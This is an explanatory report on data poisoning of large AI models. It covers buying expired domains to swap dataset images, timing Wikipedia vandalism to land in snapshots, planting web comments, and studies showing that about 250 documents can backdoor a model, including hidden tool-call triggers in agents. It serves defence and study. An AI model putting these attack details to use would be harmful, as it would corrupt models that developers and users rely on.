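# How developers of large AI models learn about data poisoning and respond to it

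## What data poisoning is and where it can enter training

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. The practice predates chatbots, and its earliest examples in computer security were attacks on spam filters and worm detectors, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attack types from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, are more exposed because they learn from more text than any staff could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers collect much of this text from the public web, and Anthropic, the company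 that trains Claude, says anyone can put something online that may end up in a model's training data.

### Three conditions

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model learns. The motive is irrelevant, so artists who alter their images to make image generators learn the wrong thing from them are poisoning data. Removing data can also qualify, although *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all published work involves inserting or substituting text, and that deletion is nearly unstudied.

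Researchers do not use the word "poisoning" consistently. According to a review by Fendley and colleagues, some mean only that an attacker supplies bad data and the victim trains on it. Others include attackers who train a compromised model themselves and hand it over, which the review calls model poisoning. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a security organisation's list of risks for language-model applications, is broader still, and covers unverified data and private information that users type in without thinking. That breadth suits a checklist but is less useful to a developer trying to work out whether there is an attacker to look for.

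Prompt injection is the attack people most often confuse with data poisoning. The attacker hides instructions in material that a trained model reads during use, such as a web page it has been asked to summarise. This doesn't change the model itself, and the effect normally ends once the text is no longer in the model's input. The same page could also be used to poison a model if its writer intended that and a crawler later collected it for training.

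Tampering with a model's weights (its stored parameters) can produce the same wrong answers as poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without hurting its performance on other biomedical tasks. Searching the training data would not have revealed the attack. Malware in a model file is even less like data poisoning. It is ordinary harmful code that runs when someone loads the file, and the model itself may be sound.

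Models also learn false things from bad data that nobody planted, such as outdated pages, biased samples and mistakes. This data contributes to hallucination, in which a model confidently states things that are untrue. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes hallucination as mainly a reliability problem because it involves no active attacker. The remedies for unplanted bad data and poisoning may still overlap, because a developer who removes false pages also removes some planted ones.

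### Who can write to the data, stage by stage

**The web crawl.** A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of such downloads, and some run crawlers of their own. Anyone with a website can put text where a crawler may collect it, and many people without one can do so through comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Automated advertising also puts outside text on other people's pages, but Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load, so the archive holds only the empty slots. Outsiders can, in principle, inspect Common Crawl but not a developer's private crawl.

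**Filtering.** The developer, or the maintainer of a public dataset, then extracts the plain text, drops duplicates, and discards pages that fail tests of length, repetition, language and quality. Outsiders cannot add text at this stage, though they can study the filters if the maintainer publishes them. Graf and colleagues ran simulated planted comments through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters. Since 3.4% of pages take comments, an attempt on a random page has roughly a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. Even that small a rate can matter, because Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

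Natural comments provide a more informative comparison. They passed the filters at a rate of 7.2%, which the team did not consider significantly different from the rate for planted comments. The filters discarded most pages of both kinds because they score the quality of whole documents, and a planted comment barely changes that score. These results come from simulation on one open pipeline. Commercial developers' crawlers and filters may behave differently, and some comment forms have bot protection that can't be seen in a saved page.

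**Pretraining** is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of the filtered text. Nobody new contributes text at this stage, but the model now learns from any poisoned text that outsiders planted earlier. The developer's staff can inspect the final data mixture, but outsiders can do so only if the developer publishes it, as the team behind the open Olmo models does. Anthropic describes Claude's pretraining data as public text from across the internet, including personal websites and blog posts, but nobody outside the company can check which pages were included.

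After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, in stages known together as post-training. Far fewer people can add training data at these stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) draws its main dividing line here, because a stranger can reach pretraining data through the web, while attacks on later stages assume access that ordinary web users lack.

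**Example answers.** People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Organisations typically get such data from crowdsourcing or open communities and find it difficult to vet, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point to outside contractors as a way in, since an attacker could become one. They add that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than how practical it is to plant text on the web. The developer can inspect all of the example answers, and the sets are small enough that reading a sample is informative.

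**Preference data.** Annotators compare two answers and mark the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which an annotator deliberately reverses rankings. The resulting model gave unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a certain word. The annotator doesn't have to write any text, so a reviewer who reads the answers may find nothing odd and would have to redo the comparisons to notice the wrong choices.

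In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever scores well, so little human text enters. The people who write the tasks and scoring rules influence what the model learns, as do the annotators whose choices shaped the reward model. Poisoned preference data can therefore do its damage one stage after it enters training. If a developer also trains on users' conversations, users can influence the model too, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Outsiders generally see none of this data.

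**Fine-tuning by customers.** Companies that build on another developer's model often train it further on data they choose and can inspect. The original developer can look at data that passes through its own fine-tuning service, but cannot see what happens to a downloaded copy. Much of the data comes from third parties. Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, hosted over 100,000 datasets when Fendley and colleagues wrote. A customer who downloads a dataset with planted examples in it is a victim of poisoning and takes the developer's place in the definition. Knowingly training the refusals out of a model is not poisoning, because the customer wants that result. Vassilev and colleagues classify it separately, as fine-tuning circumvention.

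### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

Suppose a prankster plants pages on the web so that a model trained on them answers in rhyme when a question ends with "yours from the lighthouse", and in prose otherwise. The sign-off is the trigger, the input that activates the hidden behaviour. The rhyming is the payload, what the model does when the trigger appears. The learned link between them is the backdoor. Fendley and colleagues instead call the payload "poison behavior", and Vassilev and colleagues call the trigger a "backdoor pattern".

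The prankster could instead have aimed for general degradation, by putting enough rubbish in the training data that the model might write worse for everyone. Or the planted pages might all claim that one particular lighthouse is the tallest in Europe, until the model repeats this to anyone who asks about lighthouses. This kind of slant on one subject needs no secret phrase, because an ordinary question about the subject can trigger it.

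The difference affects how easily each kind of poisoning is detected. Degradation of the whole model usually shows up in standard performance measures, as Vassilev and colleagues note about poisoned classifiers. A slant will show up if a tester happens to ask about the affected subject. A backdoor can be triggered by a phrase that testers have no reason to type. Souly and colleagues, who needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in their experiments, warn that typical evaluations can miss one for this reason.

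Slants are also awkward because they read like ordinary opinion. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed the signal of poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims about beliefs.

How well a slant survives post-training is less clear. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that 7-billion-parameter models with 0.1% poison in their pretraining data still repeated a planted false claim, that California is larger than Texas, after training on example answers and preferences. Graf and colleagues used the same proportion of poison to favour one company over a rival. After pretraining, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After training on example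 answers, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The two teams used different models, claims and measures, so neither result refutes the other. Post-training sometimes removes most of a slant, but developers cannot rely on it to do so.

### Hard cases

If a state-run news site publishes false stories to sway voters, and a model learns them after a crawler collects them, the result is propaganda that the developer failed to filter out. It falls outside the definition of data poisoning because the intended target was the voters. If the site's operators post the same stories on pages that hardly anyone visits, hoping that chatbots will repeat them, that is data poisoning, even though the text is identical. Graf and colleagues note that the two activities are close in practice because both involve spreading text widely, though a campaign aimed at crawlers may choose different sites and wording.

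A real campaign may target both human readers and models. It seems reasonable to call it poisoning if changing a model is one of its aims, even a minor one. Applying this definition is harder, because intent does not appear in the text. An investigator has to infer it from where the pages are published, who reads them and what the publisher has said. A developer deciding what to filter can mostly ignore intent, since a false story is worth removing whoever it was for, but anyone who wants to count attacks or find the culprit has to consider it.

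Suppose a humorist writes on a joke page that lighthouse keepers repaint the fog every spring, and a model later repeats this as a fact about maritime maintenance. The humorist wanted to amuse people and was not trying to influence a model, so this is accidentally harmful data. If the same person had posted it to see which chatbot would repeat it, it would be a trivial case of poisoning, since the definition does not require harm.

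### Why poisoning is hard to notice

A poisoned model can still do well on the tests that developers ordinarily run. This is close to the purpose of a backdoor, but it can also happen without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*, reports an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The models became more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored about as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Carew, who summarised the study for the newsletter JournalFeed, puts the increase in inaccurate responses at about 5%, a modest effect that was barely statistically significant.

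Examining a model or its data more closely may not reveal whether someone planted a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

The other obstacle is that the person who sees a failure usually can't see the training data behind it. A doctor who gets a wrong dosage from a chatbot can tell that it is wrong, but without the data a planted error looks exactly like a hallucination. The developer has the data but didn't see the failure, and the doctor's complaint, if it arrives at all, is one of a great many about wrong answers. A backdoor may produce no complaint, because the person most likely to type the trigger is the one who planted it.

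## The 2023 warning about web datasets and what their maintainers changed

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data does to a model, but most assumed that the attacker could already get material into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could do this cheaply to datasets in everyday use. The team came from Google, the university ETH Zurich, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence. It posted the paper in February 2023, and an expanded version appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major security conference.

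The reason is how large datasets are distributed. Some are too big to hand out, or contain images that the dataset maintainer has no right to copy. LAION-5B, for example, covers five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Its maintainer therefore publishes an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years later. Other datasets are snapshots, which are copies of a changing source taken at one time. Indexes matter mostly to developers of models that handle images, while developers of language models are more likely to depend on snapshots, especially of Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

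### Web addresses that change hands

The websites that an index points to can change after publication, even though the index itself does not. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and put new content at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that receives the new owner's images with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address. The new owner cannot alter the captions or add addresses to the index, and people who downloaded the dataset before the sale are unaffected.

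To find out how common expired domains were, the team looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. It counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, a 2022 dataset, to 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, and was generally higher in older datasets.

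The team then priced the domains and found that 60 dollars a year would have let an attacker control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or of COYO-700M (about 75,000). On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than 1,000 dollars in total. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so the earliest domains had time to expire.

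The risk depends on people still downloading the datasets, so the team bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests that arrived, about 15 million a month. Many came from search engines and other crawlers. The team therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images at addresses the team controlled, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for those images. For CC-3M, a set of captioned images also known as Conceptual Captions, these conditions reduced the count from 2,401 visitors a month to 64.

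Over six months, more than 800 downloads met the conditions. The true number is probably higher, because the test misses anyone who spread a download over several machines or took only part of a dataset. An attacker could have reached these downloads, but some of them may never have led to a trained model.

### Edits that outlive their correction

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages and does not allow crawlers to copy the live ones in bulk, so training sets that include Wikipedia normally use a snapshot. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, an open text dataset.

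Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying process reaches an article before they fix it, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the process went through the articles in a regular order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would copy a given article. They call an attack timed this way frontrunning, because the attacker's edit gets into the snapshot before the moderators' correction.

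To estimate how often the attack would work, the team went through 18 months of edit history, picked out the edits whose comments marked them as reversals, and measured how long the edits they reversed had lasted. About 32% of the reversed edits had lasted more than an hour. After allowing for errors in predicting the timing of the snapshot, the team estimated that an attacker could have placed an edit in it for 6.5% of English articles.

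Nobody has tested that estimate with real edits. It is conservative in that it uses the time least favourable to the attacker wherever the timing was uncertain, and assumes only one attempt per article. But it ignores limits on how fast a person can edit and blocks on abusive users, which Carlini and colleagues say would probably stop anyone from poisoning so much of the encyclopedia. Those limits matter less to an attacker interested in one article, for whom 6.5% is better understood as the average chance that a single attempt succeeds.

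The team repeated the analysis for 35 non-English Wikipedias and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. Estimates of the share of articles that could be poisoned ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so the same bad edit would make up a larger part of what a model learns.

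### Avoiding harm, and looking for earlier attacks

The team did not poison any public dataset. Its servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, which download tools treat as a dead link. On each domain's home page, the team explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner. The researchers also made no edits to Wikipedia, although making a few and timing their removal would have given a better estimate.

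The researchers tested whether substituted images would affect a model, but only in their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and then trained CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. The model mislabeled a chosen image for six of the ten labels they tried. In a parallel test, a filter meant to block sexual images wrongly flagged about nine of the ten harmless images tested. These are small samples from a single training run, but they show that an attacker does not need to control the captions.

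Buying lapsed domains is an old trick that criminals use to spread malware and take over email accounts, so someone might have poisoned a dataset this way before 2023. To check, the team looked for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different images.

The team had the original images for CC-3M and found one such domain among those that hosted more than ten images. Its new owner, a domain speculator, answered every request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files produced two more candidates, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their images.

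LAION-400M was harder to check because the original image files no longer existed, and the team had only the numerical summaries CLIP had produced from them. By August 2022, about 183 million images no longer closely matched their summaries, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one such image. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

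The result for CC-3M is fairly convincing. The result for LAION-400M is much less convincing, because an attacker who replaced a thousand images on a few domains could easily have escaped a sample of that size. The search also left out the other eight image datasets and Wikipedia. The team found no attack, but its search does not show that there had never been one.

### Checking each download against a hash

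To defend against split-view poisoning, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each original image in the index, beside the image's address. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The user's download program computes the hash of the file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, so a domain's new owner could not replace the image undetected.

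A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was computed. An image that was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it will pass. If the maintainer did not keep the original files and has to compute hashes from a later download, any image replaced before that download will also pass. The user also has to trust that the maintainer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the index.

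The main drawback is that harmless changes also break the match. Conceptual Captions had 3.3 million images when the team's original copy was made in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, about 62% of those still online, and leave the user with a third of the original dataset. The remaining 0.4 million images had disappeared from the web anyway.

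Most of the changes in Conceptual Captions were harmless, such as resizing. In an appendix to the February 2023 version, Carlini and colleagues looked more closely at two collections of celebrity faces. In FaceScrub, about 29% of the images they could download had changed, but a face-recognition model still identified the right person in 88% of the changed images, so a strict check would mostly throw away good ones. In PubFig, 52% had changed, and the model identified the right person in only 47% of those. Some had been replaced by placeholders or had a watermark added across the face. A developer loses little by dropping such images, whether or not anyone meant harm.

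A perceptual hash stays roughly the same when an image is resized or recompressed, so using one would keep more of the useful images. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. However, an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

As a compromise, a developer could set aside changed images only if their domains have also changed owner, and keep the rest. The researchers used this test to search for past attacks, but did not propose it as a compromise. In CC-3M it picked out only three domains, few enough for a person to inspect. It would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, and looking up the ownership history of several million domains for LAION-400M would take much more work.

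### Making snapshots slower or less predictable

A hash doesn't protect against poisoned Wikipedia data, because the bad edit is already in the official copy. The defence there is to require an edit to survive longer than moderators usually need to find it.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who cannot predict when an article will be copied has to keep the bad edit in place for the whole run. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the run lasts T hours, random ordering protects about 1 − 2.5/T of the articles from a malicious edit made at a random moment, or roughly 90% for a 24-hour run. Copying English Wikipedia already took nearly a day, so shuffling the order would add little delay. A smaller Wikipedia that takes much less time to copy would also have to spread the copying over a longer period.

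This calculation assumes that the attacker gives up once a moderator has reversed the edit. Someone with several accounts could keep putting it back.

The more thorough option is for Wikipedia to make its snapshot as usual, hold it for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime before releasing it. Changes from everyone else would have to wait for the next snapshot, since an attacker could otherwise use the extra day to delete good text. In the edit history, moderators had reversed 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so extending the wait from five minutes to a day would cut the share of vandalism left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%.

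Those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reversed, not vandalism that nobody noticed, so the real improvement would be smaller. Moderators also respond more slowly on obscure articles and in languages with few volunteers, and an attacker can target those. Waiting would not help against an edit that looks reasonable to every human reader.

### Why Common Crawl is harder to protect

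Neither defence works for Common Crawl, which recrawls the web about once a month. When a page has changed since the last crawl, its owner has usually updated it, so there is no correct version to compare it with. There are also no moderators to wait for. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in the 2023 version that someone who buys a lapsed domain can have new text collected in every later crawl for as long as they keep paying for the domain.

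Developers usually filter Common Crawl before training on it, and planted text that gets through can make up a much larger share of what remains. The team gives the example of one megabyte of text, which would be 2.5 billionths of the full archive. If it reached CC-100, a multilingual dataset built from Common Crawl, it would make up about 0.001% of the English portion or 9.1% of the portion for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

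Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only material that appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them, but they leave the details to future work. This rule would discard true information that only one site has published, so it seems better suited to image captions than to text in general. In practice, developers have to rely mainly on screening the content itself.

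### Which maintainers acted

The team contacted the maintainers of all ten image datasets and suggested that they add SHA-256 hashes. It also kept a backup of hashes for the datasets where it had original or nearly original files. The maintainers of six datasets had added hashes by the time the paper first appeared in February 2023. That timing suggests that the private warning persuaded them, although they may also have known that publication was coming.

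The table shows the share of each dataset's images on expired domains, as Carlini and colleagues reported it in the 2024 version of their paper. The last three datasets appeared after the paper's first release.

| Dataset | Year | Images on expired domains | Hashes of the image files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | Added after the warning |
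| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after the warning, as an option |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | Added after the warning |
| CC-3M (Conceptual Captions) | 2018 | 1.04% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Perceptual hashes only |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | None |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Already present, but rarely checked |
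| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Already present, but rarely checked |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | None |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | None |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | None |

FaceScrub and PubFig show that the six additions don't guarantee that users will check the hashes. Both datasets already had hashes, but neither had an official download program. The team looked at the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found only one for each that could check the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to run the check as a separate step.

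The paper is not entirely consistent about LAION. Its section on defences lists the four LAION datasets among those that now publish hashes of the image contents, but its table of datasets marks all four as having none. A note explains that LAION-5B, the collection that includes the three larger ones, came with hashes of the address and caption text, which would not reveal a changed image. The most likely explanation is that the table describes the older datasets as the team first found them. The documentation for img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets, partly supports this, as it describes LAION-5B as having hashes of the original images. However, its example uses MD5, an older hash function, rather than the SHA-256 mentioned in the paper, so the exact situation remains unclear.

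Carlini and colleagues regard the three datasets from 2023 as evidence that the problem persisted after their paper came out. They do not say whether the datasets' builders knew about the warning. Work on these datasets may have been well under way by February 2023, given that COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect. A private warning can only reach people who already maintain a dataset, so anyone starting a new one has to come across the advice some other way. Black Hat (2023), a conference for security professionals, hosted a talk on the work under the same title, but people who build datasets do not necessarily attend such conferences.

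The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new security flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. The reviewers were right that hashes are an old and well-understood remedy, but it matters more to a developer whether the datasets it downloads have them.

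According to the team's reply, LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

### Hash checks and snapshots in 2026

Adding hashes to an index helps only if the download program checks them. img2dataset accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains, so it was the most important place to add a check. An older list of its options, in img2dataset's *Easily turn a set of image urls to an image dataset*, included one that stored a hash of each downloaded image but did not compare it with the maintainer's. Carlini and colleagues added the comparison. A copy of the program's change log, *HISTORY.md*, lists it under version 1.41.0, with credit to Carlini and another contributor.

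The check is still off by default. In version 1.47.0, the release available in October 2026, img2dataset automatically records a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads. It compares that hash with the maintainer's only if the user turns on a separate option and specifies which column of the index holds the hashes. The documentation recommends this to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the discarded images will still be good. The check is hard to make automatic because some indexes have no hashes, and the rest don't all store them in the same place.

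Outsiders cannot tell how many users turn the option on. But the program records hashes by default, so a developer that left the option off can still compare its hashes with the maintainer's later, if it has kept them. This would let the developer find changed images in a dataset it downloaded years ago, though it may already have trained a model on them.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot weakness before the paper came out, according to Carlini and colleagues. They do not report that it adopted either of the defences they proposed, and it is unclear whether it has since. In August 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* still offered the traditional snapshots. It also offered regularly updated copies of the articles as readers see them, through the foundation's commercial service.

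Developers can act without waiting for Wikimedia. Wikipedia publishes a full, timestamped history of its edits, so a developer could take an ordinary snapshot, wait a day or longer, and remove any text that moderators had deleted in the meantime. This would provide much of the benefit of an official waiting period, though it would require extra processing and make the data slightly older. Outsiders cannot tell whether any commercial developers do this, because the companies disclose too little about how they prepare Wikipedia data.

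## How many poisoned documents an attack needs

An outsider who gets a few pages into a training set achieves little unless those pages are enough to change the model. Researchers state the amount needed either as a share of the training data, such as 0.1% of its tokens, or as a number of documents. It is easy to convert between the two for any one dataset, but they have different implications as datasets grow. An attack that needs a fixed share of the data requires more documents in a larger dataset, while one that needs a fixed number of documents does not.

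If an attack needs to poison 0.1% of the training data, larger datasets are harder to poison. An attacker would have to plant about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, extra clean text doesn't help, and a developer that collects more of the web also gives attackers more places to plant poisoned documents.

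Earlier work on pretraining had generally assumed that an attacker must poison a certain share of the training data. In the 2024 experiment with the false claim about California and Texas, for example, that share was 0.1%. The experiment used the same amount of text for models of every size, so it could not show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or on their number.

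### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues published a direct test in October 2025. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half as much text and with twice as much, for a total of eight combinations of model size and dataset size.

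The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions to each combination, which gave 24 configurations. Because training results vary by chance, the team ran each configuration three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise. This payload is nearly harmless, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. Many worse payloads, such as insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

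The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. It had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned it, and perplexity rose by more than 200. In Anthropic's chart of these runs, the final increase was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the final increases for the four sizes were closer together.

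The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. That was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset. The attack kept working across this roughly 22-fold difference, and the share in the largest model was about 600 times smaller than the 0.1% in earlier work.

The smallest number of poisoned documents that worked was 250, but the team tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the true minimum is unknown. Anthropic's charts suggest that it may be lower. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter runs, the text produced after the trigger began to break down once the model had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

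### Why extra clean text made little difference

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different attack, which makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy that its developers had saved halfway through. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

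The number of poisoned samples needed did depend on how they were grouped during training. A model learns in batches, adjusting its parameters once after each group of texts. When many poisoned samples fell in the same batch, the attack needed more of them. The team hypothesizes that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, so ten poisoned samples in one batch have less effect than ten spread over several. A real attacker's pages would probably be spread across batches anyway.

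One plausible reason clean text doesn't dilute the poison is that it almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little evidence against the planted link. Souly and colleagues point to another reason: larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for any dilution that does occur.

### Fine-tuning and the order of the data

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples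 in all.

The team fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the total number of examples and p the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

As p rises, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero, and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86% regardless of n. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. This small increase is why the paper's title has "near-constant" rather than "constant". The team acknowledges that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one summarises the experiment but is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

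Training settings mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how much a model changes after each batch. When the team cut it to a sixteenth of its highest setting in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know a developer's settings therefore can't know exactly how many poisoned examples to use.

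In fine-tuning, attacks also depended on position, and worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. Poisoned examples at the end worked if there were at least about 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but they failed when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs. Poisoned examples at the beginning were mostly ineffective, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero.

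Pretraining was less sensitive to timing. The team took copies of Pythia from about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through its training, and trained each on the same poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had high attack success rates after four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already trained on made no visible difference. The four batches contained only poisoned samples, about 4,100 in total, which is much more poison than 250 documents.

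Further pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly, over at least 1,700 more steps. The rate depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but it compared only three mixtures, so it drew no general rule. In another run, just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected those mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

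Training against the payload itself worked much faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on 100 German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But the team chose these examples to counter behaviour it had planted, and a developer that doesn't know the payload can't choose them so well.

### Limits that later work has tested

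Souly and colleagues left several questions open. Their pretraining payloads were harmless, their largest model was small by the standards of commercial developers, and their models did not go through realistic post-training. They also put the poison in the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could get it there.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether text planted in pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command after ordinary post-training. The attack failed in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, on models of 600 million to 4 billion parameters. It worked when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. However, these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier study.

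The agent results also don't fit very well with the idea that an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. With one kind of trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents led a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce the command on 20.8% of prompts, but a smaller model and a larger one each did so on less than 1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs at a higher dose varied widely, so the differences may be due to chance.

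*SilentCall* (2026) provides better evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though for fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It reports 161 runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in an agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. A run counted as successful if the hidden call appeared in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share showed no steady relationship with success. The number of examples was again the better predictor, but 1,000 is more than ten times the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German.

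An attacker could also use too many poisoned examples in these runs. The clean examples taught the agent to behave normally without the trigger, and when poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

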